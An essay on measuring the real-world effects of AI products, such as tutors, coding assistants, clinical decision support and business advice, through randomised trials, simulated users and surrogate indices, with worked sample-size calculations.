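The medical trial ended when participants gave their answers. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2024) also tested people after removing the AI. Their experiment involved nearly a thousand students in about fifty classrooms at a high school in Turkey, during four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some students practised with GPT Base, which resembled ordinary ChatGPT,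 and others with GPT Tutor, which had instructions designed to protect learning. A comparison group had neither.

During practice, grades were 48% higher with GPT Base than in the comparison group, and 127% higher with GPT Tutor. When students later worked without AI, those who had used GPT Base got grades 17% lower than students who had never had it. The safeguards in GPT Tutor largely removed this harm.

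These are relative changes. If comparison students had scored 30 out of 100 both times, GPT Base users would have scored about 44 in practice and 25 afterwards, and GPT Tutor users 68 in practice. GPT Base helps in the moment but harms lasting ability, so whether the result is positive or negative depends on the choice of baseline. Bastani and colleagues attribute the harm to students using the AI as a "crutch" while they practised.

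Students more than doubled their practice grades with GPT Tutor. The main finding about their later work without it is that they avoided most of the loss seen with the other tutor. GPT Tutor is often cited as a success, but this finding shows a reduced harm rather than a benefit. Both tutors gave students access to GPT-4 and differed in their instructions, which are part of the AI system, so a benchmark of the foundation model could not have distinguished them.

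AI-written help can also increase learning. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes a study of 274 people across four areas of mathematics. People who received ChatGPT's hints improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for people who received no help. Hints written by human tutors did not produce a statistically significant gain, but the difference between the two kinds of hint was not significant either. The word "equivalent" in the title is too strong, because a study of this size can miss a real difference. The result does suggest that a model can support learning when the product controls what kind of help it gives.

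How much unassisted performance matters depends on the product's purpose. A tourist who uses a translation app has little reason to care whether their Turkish improves, but a school buys an AI tutor so that students can do mathematics without it. Professionals fall in between. A doctor may always have an AI to hand, but still needs enough skill to recognise a bad suggestion. Bastani and colleagues make the same point about anyone who relies on a fallible system. An evaluation of a tool for doctors could therefore test both whether they catch planted errors and how well they work without the tool.

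### Speed, and the feeling of speed

METR, a nonprofit that tests the capabilities of AI systems, studied a group with much more expertise. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 software developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks that they wanted to do, and the equivalent of a coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each. Those who could use AI mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor, with the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. The measure was:

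S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

S was +19%, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%, so a task that took 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it. The developers had forecast that AI would save them 24% of their time. Afterwards, they still believed it had saved them 20%, which would have meant 80 minutes for the same task. Specialists in economics and machine learning had predicted time savings of 39% and 38%, respectively.

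S measures the effect of allowing AI, since developers could decline to use it even when they had permission. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to other settings, because these developers knew their large, demanding projects unusually well. In earlier experiments with simpler, artificial coding tasks, people finished 21% to 56% faster with AI.

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (METR, 2026) reports a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers returned from the first experiment, and their tasks took 18% less time with AI (interval −38% to +9%). The 47 newcomers' tasks took 4% less time (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true savings are probably larger, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to join, especially after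 METR cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one developer completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden.

Leaving out the tasks where AI helps most can make a study understate the time saved. Suppose, for example, that AI halves the time for one-third of a developer's work and saves 5% on the rest. The average saving is 20% (⅓ × 50% + ⅔ × 5%). If the developer keeps the first kind of task out of the study, the measured saving is 5%.

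Some of this selection was present in the first trial too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls not submitting tasks that seemed too important or daunting to attempt without AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzes the second experiment and estimates a time saving of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers expected to finish much faster with AI, which suggests that developers can partly tell which tasks will benefit. If that pattern extends to the tasks they withheld, the average saving across all their work would be higher than 6%.

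### Where better models produced better results

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids the problem of withheld tasks by giving everyone the same one. In this pilot, METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active work to make a model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because both groups had AI, the pilot does not show how either would have done without it, but it is direct evidence that a better model can make its users more productive.

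The medical trial offers much less support for such a link. Tested alone, Llama 3 named a relevant condition most often (99%), followed by GPT-4o (95%) and Command R+ (91%). In conversations with users, Command R+ mentioned one most often (73%), yet its users named the fewest relevant conditions on average. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but in this trial neither a model's knowledge nor its suggestions reliably determined what people concluded.

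A plausible explanation is that users can check some answers more easily than others. Someone speeding up a script can run it to see whether a suggestion worked, and the result can also guide the model, but someone with a headache cannot test which of two diagnoses is right. If this explanation is right, users should get the fullest benefit of a better model on tasks that give quick, clear feedback and leave the user little to explain.

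Physical work adds more steps between advice and result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks over eight weeks with either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. Models of this kind had beaten experts on biology benchmarks, but 5.2% of the AI group completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group.

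Those percentages represent four and five people, so the trial had little power to detect a difference in completion. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks and tended to get further through the steps. A pooled analysis of the tasks estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. A modest benefit fits these data better than no benefit, but the gain was much smaller than the benchmark scores might have led people to expect.

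### Whether simulated users can close the gap

Human trials are slow and expensive, so researchers have tried replacing the participants with language models. Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations, instructing it to use plain language and no medical knowledge. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real participants did. Across scenarios, their scores for naming conditions were unrelated to real participants' scores, and their scores for choosing a response were only weakly related. The simulated patients also varied too little, choosing the right response either every time or never in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario.

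Training a model on real conversations helps it predict real users' accuracy. Chang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on what people had typed and answered for 237 of their questions, then tested it on the other 159. The table shows how well three methods predicted real users' accuracy on those 159 questions.

| Method | Correlation, GPT-4o users | Correlation, Llama users |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated user before fine-tuning | 0.41 | 0.39 |
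| Simulated user after fine-tuning | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| No user: the AI alone, answering freely | 0.49 | 0.61 |

Fine-tuning raised the correlations by 22 and 26 points. Without it, the simulator made too few of the mistakes people make and overestimated how well they would do. But for Llama, the fine-tuned simulator was only 4 points better than testing the AI without a simulated user. Even after fine-tuning, the simulator's predictions for a single question were wrong by 15 to 17 percentage points on average.

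The test also used new questions but the same two models and the same kind of participant. It therefore doesn't show whether simulated users would match real ones when the model is new or the users differ from those in the training data, which is what a product team would usually want to know. Simulated users seem most useful for finding faults cheaply before a human study, such as a chatbot that never asks for a missing symptom. Before using them in place of a human study, a team would need a human study showing that they behave like its own users.

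### A human-impact test without humans

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated users on a much larger scale. It compiles 809 metrics from 26 benchmarks of how an AI should treat people. 460 of the metrics measure a beneficial behaviour, such as encouraging users to reason for themselves, and 349 measure a harmful one, such as encouraging excessive use. Each metric has three scenarios, each with a teenage and an adult version. Testing ten models on all of them produces 48,540 conversations of six turns each.

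In one scenario, a simulated learner asks the AI to choose between a design course and a programming course for them. The learner presses for an answer and may mention that enrolment closes soon. An LLM judge then determines whether the AI still invited the learner to weigh their own interests. Across all the tests, the models showed the beneficial behaviours 68.7% of the time and avoided the harmful ones 53.1% of the time.

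Despite its name, ImpactBench produces model-level metrics. No real people take a course, so it can't measure whether they are glad or sorry a year later that they did. Human experts agreed with the judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed, which is evidence that it identifies the behaviours correctly, but not that those behaviours make people better off. The simulated users try to provoke failures, as red-teamers do, so the 53.1% result does not describe ordinary use.

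Such a test can still be useful. One of its examples of harmful behaviour is completing a student's task without any teaching. GPT Base would probably have done this more often than GPT Tutor, so the benchmark might have ranked the two products correctly before any student used them. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say that evaluators ultimately need to relate the behaviours to validated human outcomes. For this metric, evaluators could score several tutors and check whether students who used the higher-scoring ones later perform better without help. Until a metric has been checked in this way, it is a hypothesis about what helps people, and some of these hypotheses have more research behind them than others.

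### Measuring knowledge, feeling and behaviour

The Agency Fund divides Level 3 outcomes into cognitive ones (what people understand or can do), affective ones (how they feel) and behavioural ones (what they do). Evaluators can measure these with records of behaviour in the app, short surveys, analysis of users' language, or evidence from outside the app, such as tests and teachers' reports.

Surveys are the most direct way to find out how someone feels. The Agency Fund recommends asking two to four questions at natural breaks in the chat, preferably from validated scales, with statements such as "I feel more confident". But people can feel confident without having the skill. The METR developers were experienced and confident, yet they misjudged their own speed by 39 percentage points. In the laboratory study by Hong and colleagues, people with AI valued its help less over time, while people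 without it increasingly believed that it would have helped them.

People can recall what they did more easily than they can estimate what they would have done without AI. In the METR trial, developers recorded how long each task took, and these self-reported times showed a slowdown that the same developers missed when they estimated the overall effect of AI. Students' answers to "How many problems did you finish yesterday?" are therefore more trustworthy than their answers to "How much has the tutor helped you?", which require them to guess how they would have done without the tutor.

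Software can also look for changes in what users write. Sentiment analysis estimates whether a message is positive or negative, and dictionary tools count words linked to psychological states. The Agency Fund suggests, for example, that more use of "we" may indicate a greater sense of connection, and that longer, more complex sentences may indicate a better command of a subject. These measures cost little and require no extra effort from users, but they are easy to misinterpret. A student's sentences may be more complex only because they were pasted from a textbook, and a tool that counts negative words may score "I'm not worried any more" as negative. Users may also pick up a chatbot's phrases without understanding the subject, and a language model that scores their messages for confidence can at best detect how confident they sound.

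Counts of behaviour record what people actually did, but a count can rise without the benefit. Kwa (2026) uses Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming that a line of code is as good and as concise as before, he infers that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) reports data from 718 firms, where AI tools raised coding productivity but software output did not rise in proportion. With AI agents, reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision.

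For products that simulate expertise, the Agency Fund advises testing people without the AI. For the tutor, the test should include students who stopped using it as well as those who never had it. Suppose 35 of every 100 students given the tutor still use it and score 60 on the test, while the 65 who stopped score 45. Students who never had it average 50. An evaluator who tests only current users would report a gain of 10 marks, but the average for everyone who received the tutor is 50.25, so it made almost no difference.

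## Measuring effects on health, learning and income

Exam marks, illnesses and profits change for many reasons unrelated to AI. To isolate a product's causal effect, an impact evaluation needs an estimate of what would have happened without the product. People's own past outcomes are usually a poor basis for that estimate.

A trial of AI business advice in Kenya shows why a before-and-after comparison needs a control group. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues gave a randomly chosen half of 640 small-business owners an assistant built on GPT-4. Those owners' average monthly profits rose 37%, from 19,010 Kenyan shillings before they got the assistant to 25,987 afterwards. But the profits of owners who didn't get it also rose 28%, from 20,097 shillings to 25,699. Most of the growth would have happened anyway, perhaps because of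 the season, inflation or the tendency of young businesses to grow. The two rises differ by 1,375 shillings, and profits varied so much between owners that this difference could easily be due to chance.

Before-and-after comparisons mislead most when people turn to a product at a low point. Patients see a clinician when they feel ill, and parents look for a tutor after a bad test. Many of those patients and students would have improved without help.

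### Ways to build a comparison

A randomised trial works only if its groups stay comparable to the end, which they may not if people drop out. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) randomly assigned 452 programming students at the Technical University of Munich to a guided AI tutor, ordinary ChatGPT or no AI, but analysed only 275 after exclusions. If weak students were more likely to drop out when they had no AI, the remaining groups would differ in ability as well as in access to AI. A trial also relies on the assumption that giving the product to one person doesn't change the results of someone in the other group.

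If a team can't withhold a product, for example because it is already free to everyone, the team can still randomise who gets a reminder or some training. This is called an encouragement design. Suppose 45% of encouraged students use a maths tutor, compared with 15% of the others, and the encouraged group's exam marks are 0.06 standard deviations higher. (The standard deviation measures how widely marks spread around the average.) If encouragement raises marks only by getting more students to use the tutor, the extra 30% of students account for the whole difference, so the tutor raised their marks by 0.06/0.30 = 0.2 standard deviations. This estimate would be wrong if the training also taught students how to revise. The calculation also assumes that encouragement doesn't discourage anyone from using the tutor, and it applies only to students who used the tutor because they were encouraged.

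Difference-in-differences compares changes over time in two groups that were not randomly assigned. If marks rise by 8 points in schools that adopt an AI tutor and by 5 points in schools that don't, the estimated effect is 3 points. The method assumes that marks would have risen equally in both groups without the tutor. But a head teacher who adopts AI early may also have hired a good maths teacher that year, and the estimate would then include that teacher's effect. Evaluators can check whether marks changed by similar amounts in both groups in earlier years, but that doesn't prove they would have done so this year without the tutor.

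Regression discontinuity compares people just above and just below a cut-off. Suppose a school gives the tutor to every student who scores below 40 in September. Students who scored 39 and 41 are nearly alike, so a sudden jump in June marks at the cut-off is good evidence of an effect. This assumes that teachers didn't move any scores across the cut-off, and that the cut-off doesn't also decide who gets a remedial class. The estimate applies only to students who scored close to 40.

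The UK government's guidance tells evaluators of public AI projects to look for an experimental method first. When an experiment isn't feasible or appropriate, they should consider alternatives such as statistical matching, which compares users with non-users who have similar records. Matching is risky for an app that people choose to open, because records rarely capture how keen someone is. The guidance also recommends theory-based methods for complicated situations, such as a chatbot launched during a wider overhaul of a public service. Evaluators using these methods gather several kinds of evidence on whether each step in the theory of change happened, but don't try to measure the size of the effect.

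Randomised trials can still be misinterpreted, as one of the guidance's invented examples shows. Officials who use an AI fraud detector reject 10% of 20,000 grant applications, and officials without it reject 5% of another 20,000. Appeals succeed against the same proportion of rejections in both groups, so the guidance concludes that the detector did not lead officials to reject more legitimate applications. But officials with the detector rejected twice as many applications, so if appeals overturn 4% of rejections, they wrongly rejected at least 80 applicants, compared with at least 40 in the other group.

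### How low use makes a trial larger

A well-designed trial can still be too small to detect a product's effect. The sample size it needs depends on the average difference between the groups, which is much smaller than the benefit to users when many people ignore the product. If 30% of students offered an AI tutor use it, users gain 0.2 standard deviations, and the rest gain nothing, the average effect of the offer is 0.30 × 0.2 = 0.06 standard deviations.

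Let n be the number of students in each group, and measure marks in standard deviations. The difference between the two averages varies by chance with a standard error of √(2/n). For an 80% probability of detecting a true effect d at 5% significance, d has to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the significance test plus 0.84 for the 80% power). Setting d = 2.8√(2/n) and solving for n gives:

n = 15.68 / d²

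If every student used the tutor, the effect size (d) would be 0.2 and the trial would need 392 students per group. If only 30% used it, d would be 0.06 and the trial would need about 4,356 per group, which is about 11 times as many (1/0.30²). These figures assume that evaluators randomise individual students.

Leaving out the 70% who never used the tutor would make the comparison unfair, but evaluators can let students sign up first and then randomly choose which of them to offer it to. If 90% of the students offered the tutor use it, the effect of the offer is 0.18 and each group needs only 484 students. However, the result then applies only to students keen enough to sign up.

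Adjusting for earlier test marks that have a correlation of 0.7 with final marks also cuts the required sample by about half, to roughly 2,220 students per group when 30% of students use the product. Improving the product may be cheaper than either approach. If a better sign-up process doubled use to 60% and the average gain per user stayed the same, the trial would need about 1,089 students per group, even without adjusting for earlier marks.

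### Fewer clinical errors, but no clear change for patients

J-PAL observes that few trials of AI programmes have been completed so far. In health, some of the most informative evidence comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who train for three years and then intern for one. Penda's AI Consult tool checks clinicians' notes during the visit. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern, and a red alert for a serious one. Clinicians must acknowledge a red alert but can reject its advice.

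*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compares nearly 40,000 visits to 106 clinicians at Penda, which had randomly chosen about half of them to have the AI Consult tool. Physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool rated a random sample of the notes. After a one-month introduction, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%) than those without it.

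The results for patients were less clear. In phone calls eight days later, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients. This difference could be due to chance, and Penda reached only about 39% of patients. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial whose main outcome was patients' health. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and OpenAI had no role in its design or analysis. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics, and counted treatment failures over 14 days. A failure could be a return visit with the same symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency care,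 or harm such as a missed diagnosis. The table gives odds ratios, which compare the odds of each outcome with and without the tool; 1 means no difference.

| Outcome | Odds ratio with AI Consult | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Notes record an appropriate diagnosis | 1.74 | 1.28 to 2.36 |
| Notes record an appropriate treatment plan | 1.71 | 1.25 to 2.34 |
| Patient reports high satisfaction | 1.02 | 0.70 to 1.49 |
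| Treatment fails within 14 days | 0.77 | 0.55 to 1.08 |
| Patient dies or goes into hospital | 0.77 | 0.30 to 1.94 |

Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group, but after adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio for failure was 0.77, which favors the AI group. The adjustment matters because one clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the AI group's patients but only 9% of the control group's. It is reasonable, but a benefit that appears only after adjustment, with an interval that includes 1, is weak evidence that patients did better.

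The trial by Agweyu and colleagues is weak evidence that patients did not benefit from the tool. They estimate that it prevented five failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer failures to one more. They had planned the trial to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, an unusually large effect for advice that clinicians could ignore. By the same sample-size calculation, detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% would take about 16,000 patients in each group. Detecting modest changes in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

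Patients in the Penda project may not have recovered noticeably better, even though OpenAI noted when presenting the project that leading models often outperform experts on diagnostic reasoning. Two findings help explain why.

Clinicians often didn't take good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% entirely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed 20%, partly followed 57% and ignored the rest, and the experts considered 72% of these decisions unjustified. In the earlier study, Penda had coached clinicians and shown them how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. The trial added no such incentives.

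Most errors also didn't lead to a treatment failure that the trial could count. The figures from Korom and colleagues imply that clinicians without the tool made a treatment error in about 57% of visits, yet only 2% of the trial's control patients had a treatment failure. Many people with minor infections recover even if the clinician prescribes the wrong drug. Other errors take longer than 14 days to cause harm. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a Nairobi clinician, believes she would have missed an infant's heart defect without AI Consult. If a child with a missed defect stayed well for two weeks, the trial might count the visit as a success.

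The tool may still save money. In an unplanned analysis, Agweyu and colleagues found that spending on antibiotics was $0.15 lower per patient in the AI group, while the model cost $0.04 per patient. This comparison leaves out the cost of building and maintaining the software.

### Tutoring trials with different comparisons

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in Nigeria of a six-week programme in which first-year senior secondary students practised English with Microsoft Copilot, then running on GPT-4. The programme raised scores on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI by 0.31 standard deviations, a statistically significant gain. Students would probably pick up some digital skills and knowledge of AI just by using Copilot. The estimated effect on English, the main outcome, was 0.23 standard deviations, enough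 to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. San Martin and Sajid (2025) reran the paper's code for the World Bank and reproduced every result, which makes a coding error unlikely but doesn't test the design of the trial.

A gain of 0.23 is substantial for six weeks, but it is the effect of the whole programme, including any extra time students spent on English because of it. A school that only hands out Copilot logins shouldn't expect the same gain. GPT-4's fluency in English would have suggested that it could help, but a model score could not have predicted the result. In Bastani and colleagues' experiment, students who practised maths with a plain version of GPT-4 did worse afterwards than students without it.

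*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the maths platform Eedi, reports a trial that compared AI and human tutors with 165 students at five UK secondary schools. LearnLM, a model that Google adapted for teaching, drafted chat messages to students, and expert tutors revised the drafts where necessary until they would have been happy to send them themselves. The tutors approved 76.4% of the drafts with at most two characters changed. Students whose messages came from LearnLM did at least as well on every learning outcome as those who chatted with human tutors.

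This is roughly the result one would expect from the approval rate, but tutors rewrote the drafts they disliked, so the trial doesn't show how students would fare with LearnLM alone. The trial was also small. By the formula above, a simple comparison of 165 students split in half would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least 0.44 standard deviations, nearly twice the effect on English in Nigeria. The trial could therefore have missed a real disadvantage, even though it found that students did "at least as well". Still, it compared supervised LearnLM with human tutors, which is a harder test than a comparison with no tutoring.

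### An average that hid gains and losses

The Kenyan business owners used their AI assistant through WhatsApp. It answered each question with three to five suggestions, and owners could type a suggestion's number to learn more about it. The control group got links to business training guides. Otis and colleagues found no detectable average effect on revenues and profits over the following months (p = 0.32).

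They then compared owners whose businesses had been doing better or worse than the median before the trial. The assistant lowered revenues and profits by nearly 10% among the weaker half and may have raised them by over 15% among the stronger half. If the effects were a 10% loss and a 15% gain, the simple average would be a gain of only 2.5%, which a trial of this size would probably miss. A funder who saw only the average might conclude that the assistant was harmless, when it had probably hurt the owners most in need of help.

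The evidence for the loss in the weaker half (p = 0.02) is stronger than the evidence for the gain in the stronger half (p = 0.09). The difference between the halves had a p-value of 0.02. All three p-values are corrected for testing several effects, because researchers who compare enough groups will eventually find a difference by chance. Otis and colleagues found no differences by gender or by previous use of ChatGPT.

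Stronger and weaker owners asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. Among weaker owners, 41% of the control group mentioned discounts or advertising when describing changes to their business, and the assistant raised that share by about 12 percentage points. The researchers explain in *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East) that such generic steps often raised costs or cut margins without bringing in enough new customers. Stronger owners more often chose ideas that suited their business. For example, a car-wash owner began selling cold drinks to waiting customers.

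Earlier studies of AI on narrower tasks, such as writing emails, had generally found that the weakest workers gained most, so someone relying on them would have expected the opposite of what happened in Kenya. An expert rating the assistant's suggestions one by one could not have foreseen the loss either, because advice such as "lower your prices" can help one shop and ruin another.

Trials need to be much larger to compare effects between groups than to estimate an average effect. If a sample is split into two equal groups, the difference between their effects has a standard error twice that of the average effect, so detecting a difference as large as the average effect takes four times as many people. The UK guidance suggests recruiting extra people from small but important groups and correcting for this when calculating the overall average.

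### Problems that AI products add

Some of the usual difficulties of running trials are worse for AI products, because the software changes quickly, is easy to copy from and has many substitutes. The first difficulty is choosing a comparison. The most useful one is what people would get if the funder spent nothing on the product, or spent the same money on the best alternative. A trial can include both, but each additional group needs its own participants, and the gain over a good alternative is smaller and so harder to detect. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* includes only studies with a control group that had no AI and a test that students took unassisted. This makes results easier to compare across studies, but leaves out comparisons with human tutors, which matter to schools that employ them.

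People in the control group may also find a similar product on their own. Suppose 30% of students offered the tutor use it, but 20% of the control group use a free chatbot that is just as good. The difference in use falls to 10 percentage points and the average effect to 0.02, so the required sample rises to 39,200 students per group. The trial would still correctly estimate what the tutor adds when free chatbots are available, but it could not show whether AI tutoring works. Evaluators should therefore ask both groups what else they use. Otis and colleagues also did not mention AI in their recruitment advertisement, so that it wouldn't prompt owners in the control group to try a chatbot, and they restricted their assistant to approved phone numbers.

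Such precautions don't affect what people already do. According to the appendix by Otis and colleagues, 36% of owners were already using ChatGPT at least once a week, but their later magazine article reports that 80% had never used generative AI. These figures are incompatible. If the first is right, the trial mostly tested what a tailored assistant adds for people who could already use a chatbot, whereas the second would mean it came closer to testing AI advice against none.

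If the product changes during a trial, researchers may not know which version produced the result. The Center for Global Development recommends testing a single frozen version or a few labelled ones, and keeping a group that never gets the product. Agweyu and colleagues used one release of GPT-4o with fixed instructions throughout. Freezing the version means participants miss out on improvements, and the team may finish with evidence about a version it no longer wants to use.

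Labelling versions avoids this drawback, but the results are harder to interpret. During the first month of the earlier Penda study, engineers made AI Consult faster and adjusted its alerts, and afterwards Penda started coaching clinicians. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month (interval −3% to 11%) and 13% later. Each figure comes from a fair comparison with the control group at the time, but the change between them is not a fair measure of improvement, because software, coaching and experience all changed together. The intervals also overlap. To find out whether a particular change helped, Penda would have had to randomise it.

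AI can also improve the measurement without improving the outcome. A student can get better homework marks by copying the AI's answers, for example. The problem is less obvious in the medical notes at Penda. AI Consult prompts clinicians to record more, and in the later trial they could copy parts of its suggestions into the notes. The experts who rated the notes didn't know which clinicians had the tool, but they may still have given credit for the AI's writing. Evaluators can avoid this by measuring something the AI can't write, such as marks on an unassisted exam or whether the patient recovered. Such outcomes usually cost more to collect, and many of them change less in response to the AI, which is why it was hard to draw a firm conclusion from the trial that measured a patient outcome.

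Finally, Penda's clinicians worked alongside colleagues in the other group and could have passed on tips from AI Consult, which would make the groups more alike and hide some of the benefit. Results from the earlier study suggest that any such sharing had little effect. The proportion of visits that triggered a red alert at the outset fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, but stayed between 45% and 50% among the others, whose alerts the software recorded without showing them. Previous exposure is a greater concern. The later trial began four days after the earlier study ended, so its control group may have included clinicians who had just spent eleven weeks learning from the tool.

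Randomising whole clinics, schools or villages reduces sharing, as in the Nakuru trial of FarmerChat, but requires more people because members of a group resemble one another. The required sample grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ is the share of variation in outcomes that lies between groups. With classes of 25 and a ρ of 0.1, the factor is 3.4. The trial of the AI tutor with 30% use would then need nearly 15,000 students in each arm instead of 4,356.

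### Whether trials are too slow

Many developers object that trials take too long for products that change every month. The Penda trial supports their case. It enrolled its last patient in July 2025 and was published in mid-2026, when far better models than GPT-4o had long been available. Agweyu and colleagues call their result a "temporal benchmark" rather than a fixed estimate of what the technology can do.

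Much of that delay came after the trial. Enrolment took twelve weeks and each patient's follow-up took two, so Penda could have had a preliminary answer that autumn. The Nigerian programme lasted six weeks. The UK guidance recommends rapid evaluations while a product is still changing quickly, and fuller ones later. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) applies a similar idea to Medly, an AI platform that gives students practice and feedback for science GCSEs, the exams that pupils in England usually take at sixteen. Practitioners run rapid randomised trials comparing it with students' usual revision while the platform continues to develop. However, a short trial can only detect benefits that appear quickly.

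A trial can also test a product design that outlasts the model. AI Consult reviews every visit automatically, interrupts only for serious problems, and leaves the decision to the clinician. Penda built it so that engineers could replace GPT-4o with another model. If the trial's result depends mainly on this design, the result will still be informative after the model is replaced.

A trial's result depends more on the product's design for some products than for others. At Penda, how clinicians responded to the alerts was a bigger weakness than the quality of the alerts. A better model might catch more of the problems that GPT-4o missed, but clinicians could ignore those alerts too, so the trial's result is likely to stay relevant until Penda gets clinicians to act on the alerts. By contrast, if a voice tutor failed because it couldn't recognize words spoken in children's accents, a new speech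 model might solve the problem immediately and make the old trial obsolete.

Penda can partly check whether its existing trial applies to a new model, because AI Consult can run in the background without showing its alerts to anyone. Penda could run the new model this way for a week and compare its alerts with the current model's. If the new model flagged mostly the same visits for the same reasons, the trial's results would probably still apply. If it caught many serious diagnoses that the current model missed, Penda would have good reason to run another trial.

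## Predicting long-term outcomes from early measures

Even a short trial takes longer than most product decisions. Suppose the nonprofit behind the homework tutor gives a new version to a randomly chosen half of its students in October. Three weeks later, it knows how often each student opens the tutor and how well they score on a short quiz taken without it. The exam is in June, but the engineers have to decide now whether to keep the new version.

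### Correlates, mediators and surrogates

A correlate is any early measure that tends to rise and fall with the outcome. For example, students' weekly sessions with an AI tutor might correlate with their marks simply because keen students use the tutor more. Changing a correlate does not necessarily change the outcome, so an evening reminder could double the number of sessions without changing marks.

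A mediator lies on the causal path from the product to the outcome. If an AI tutor gets students to correct more of their own mistakes, and correcting mistakes raises their marks, then self-correction is a mediator. It may account for only part of the tutor's effect, though, since the tutor could also affect marks by making students more confident or by cutting into their sleep.

A surrogate is a measure, or a set of measures, that accounts for the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. In 1989 the statistician R. L. Prentice proposed the standard criterion, which is that once we know the surrogate, knowing who received the treatment doesn't help us predict the outcome. If quiz scores and number of sessions together are a surrogate, then two students who match on both, and who had the same marks last year, should have the same expected mark in June, even if only one of them had the new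 version.

Surrogates don't have to predict the outcome perfectly, although IDinsight describes them more loosely as measures that can "fully predict" it when combined. Illness and luck also affect exams, so a surrogate may predict individual marks rather badly and still capture everything that the tutor changed. Last year's marks may predict this year's very well, but they predate a version released in October, so they can't show its effect.

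A theory of change is a good place to look for mediators because it lists the steps by which the product should work. But drawing an arrow from practice to exam marks doesn't establish that practice raises marks, or by how much. Surrogacy is even harder to establish because it requires that no path from the tutor to the exam bypasses the early measures, and a team can leave such a path out of the diagram because nobody thought of it.

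### How the surrogate index works

The Center for Global Development's brief on the Playbook warns that no single early metric reliably predicts long-term development outcomes, and suggests building a surrogate index from Level 2 and Level 3 metrics instead. The method, from *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025), combines two datasets, neither of which is enough alone.

One is a short experiment, which records who received the treatment and their early measures, S, but ends before the outcome, Y. The other is usually older. It records the early measures and the outcome, but not the treatment. Both can include background facts, X, that the treatment can't affect, such as last year's marks. The calculation has three steps:

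1. In the dataset that contains the outcome, estimate the average outcome for people with each combination of early measures and background: h(s, x) = E[Y given S = s, X = x].
2. In the experiment, put each person's early measures and background into h to get a predicted outcome.
3. Subtract the control group's average prediction from the treatment group's average prediction.

If h is a weighted sum, this means multiplying the treatment's effect on each early measure by that measure's weight and adding up the results. The weights come from data on how well each measure predicts the outcome, which is better than relying on a manager's intuition that sessions matter more than quizzes. The prediction equals the true long-term effect if three assumptions hold.

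Treatment must be unconfounded, meaning that the groups being compared would have had similar outcomes without the treatment, after adjusting for background characteristics. Random assignment ensures this. Comparing students who chose to update the app with students who didn't would violate the assumption, because those who updated may be more motivated.

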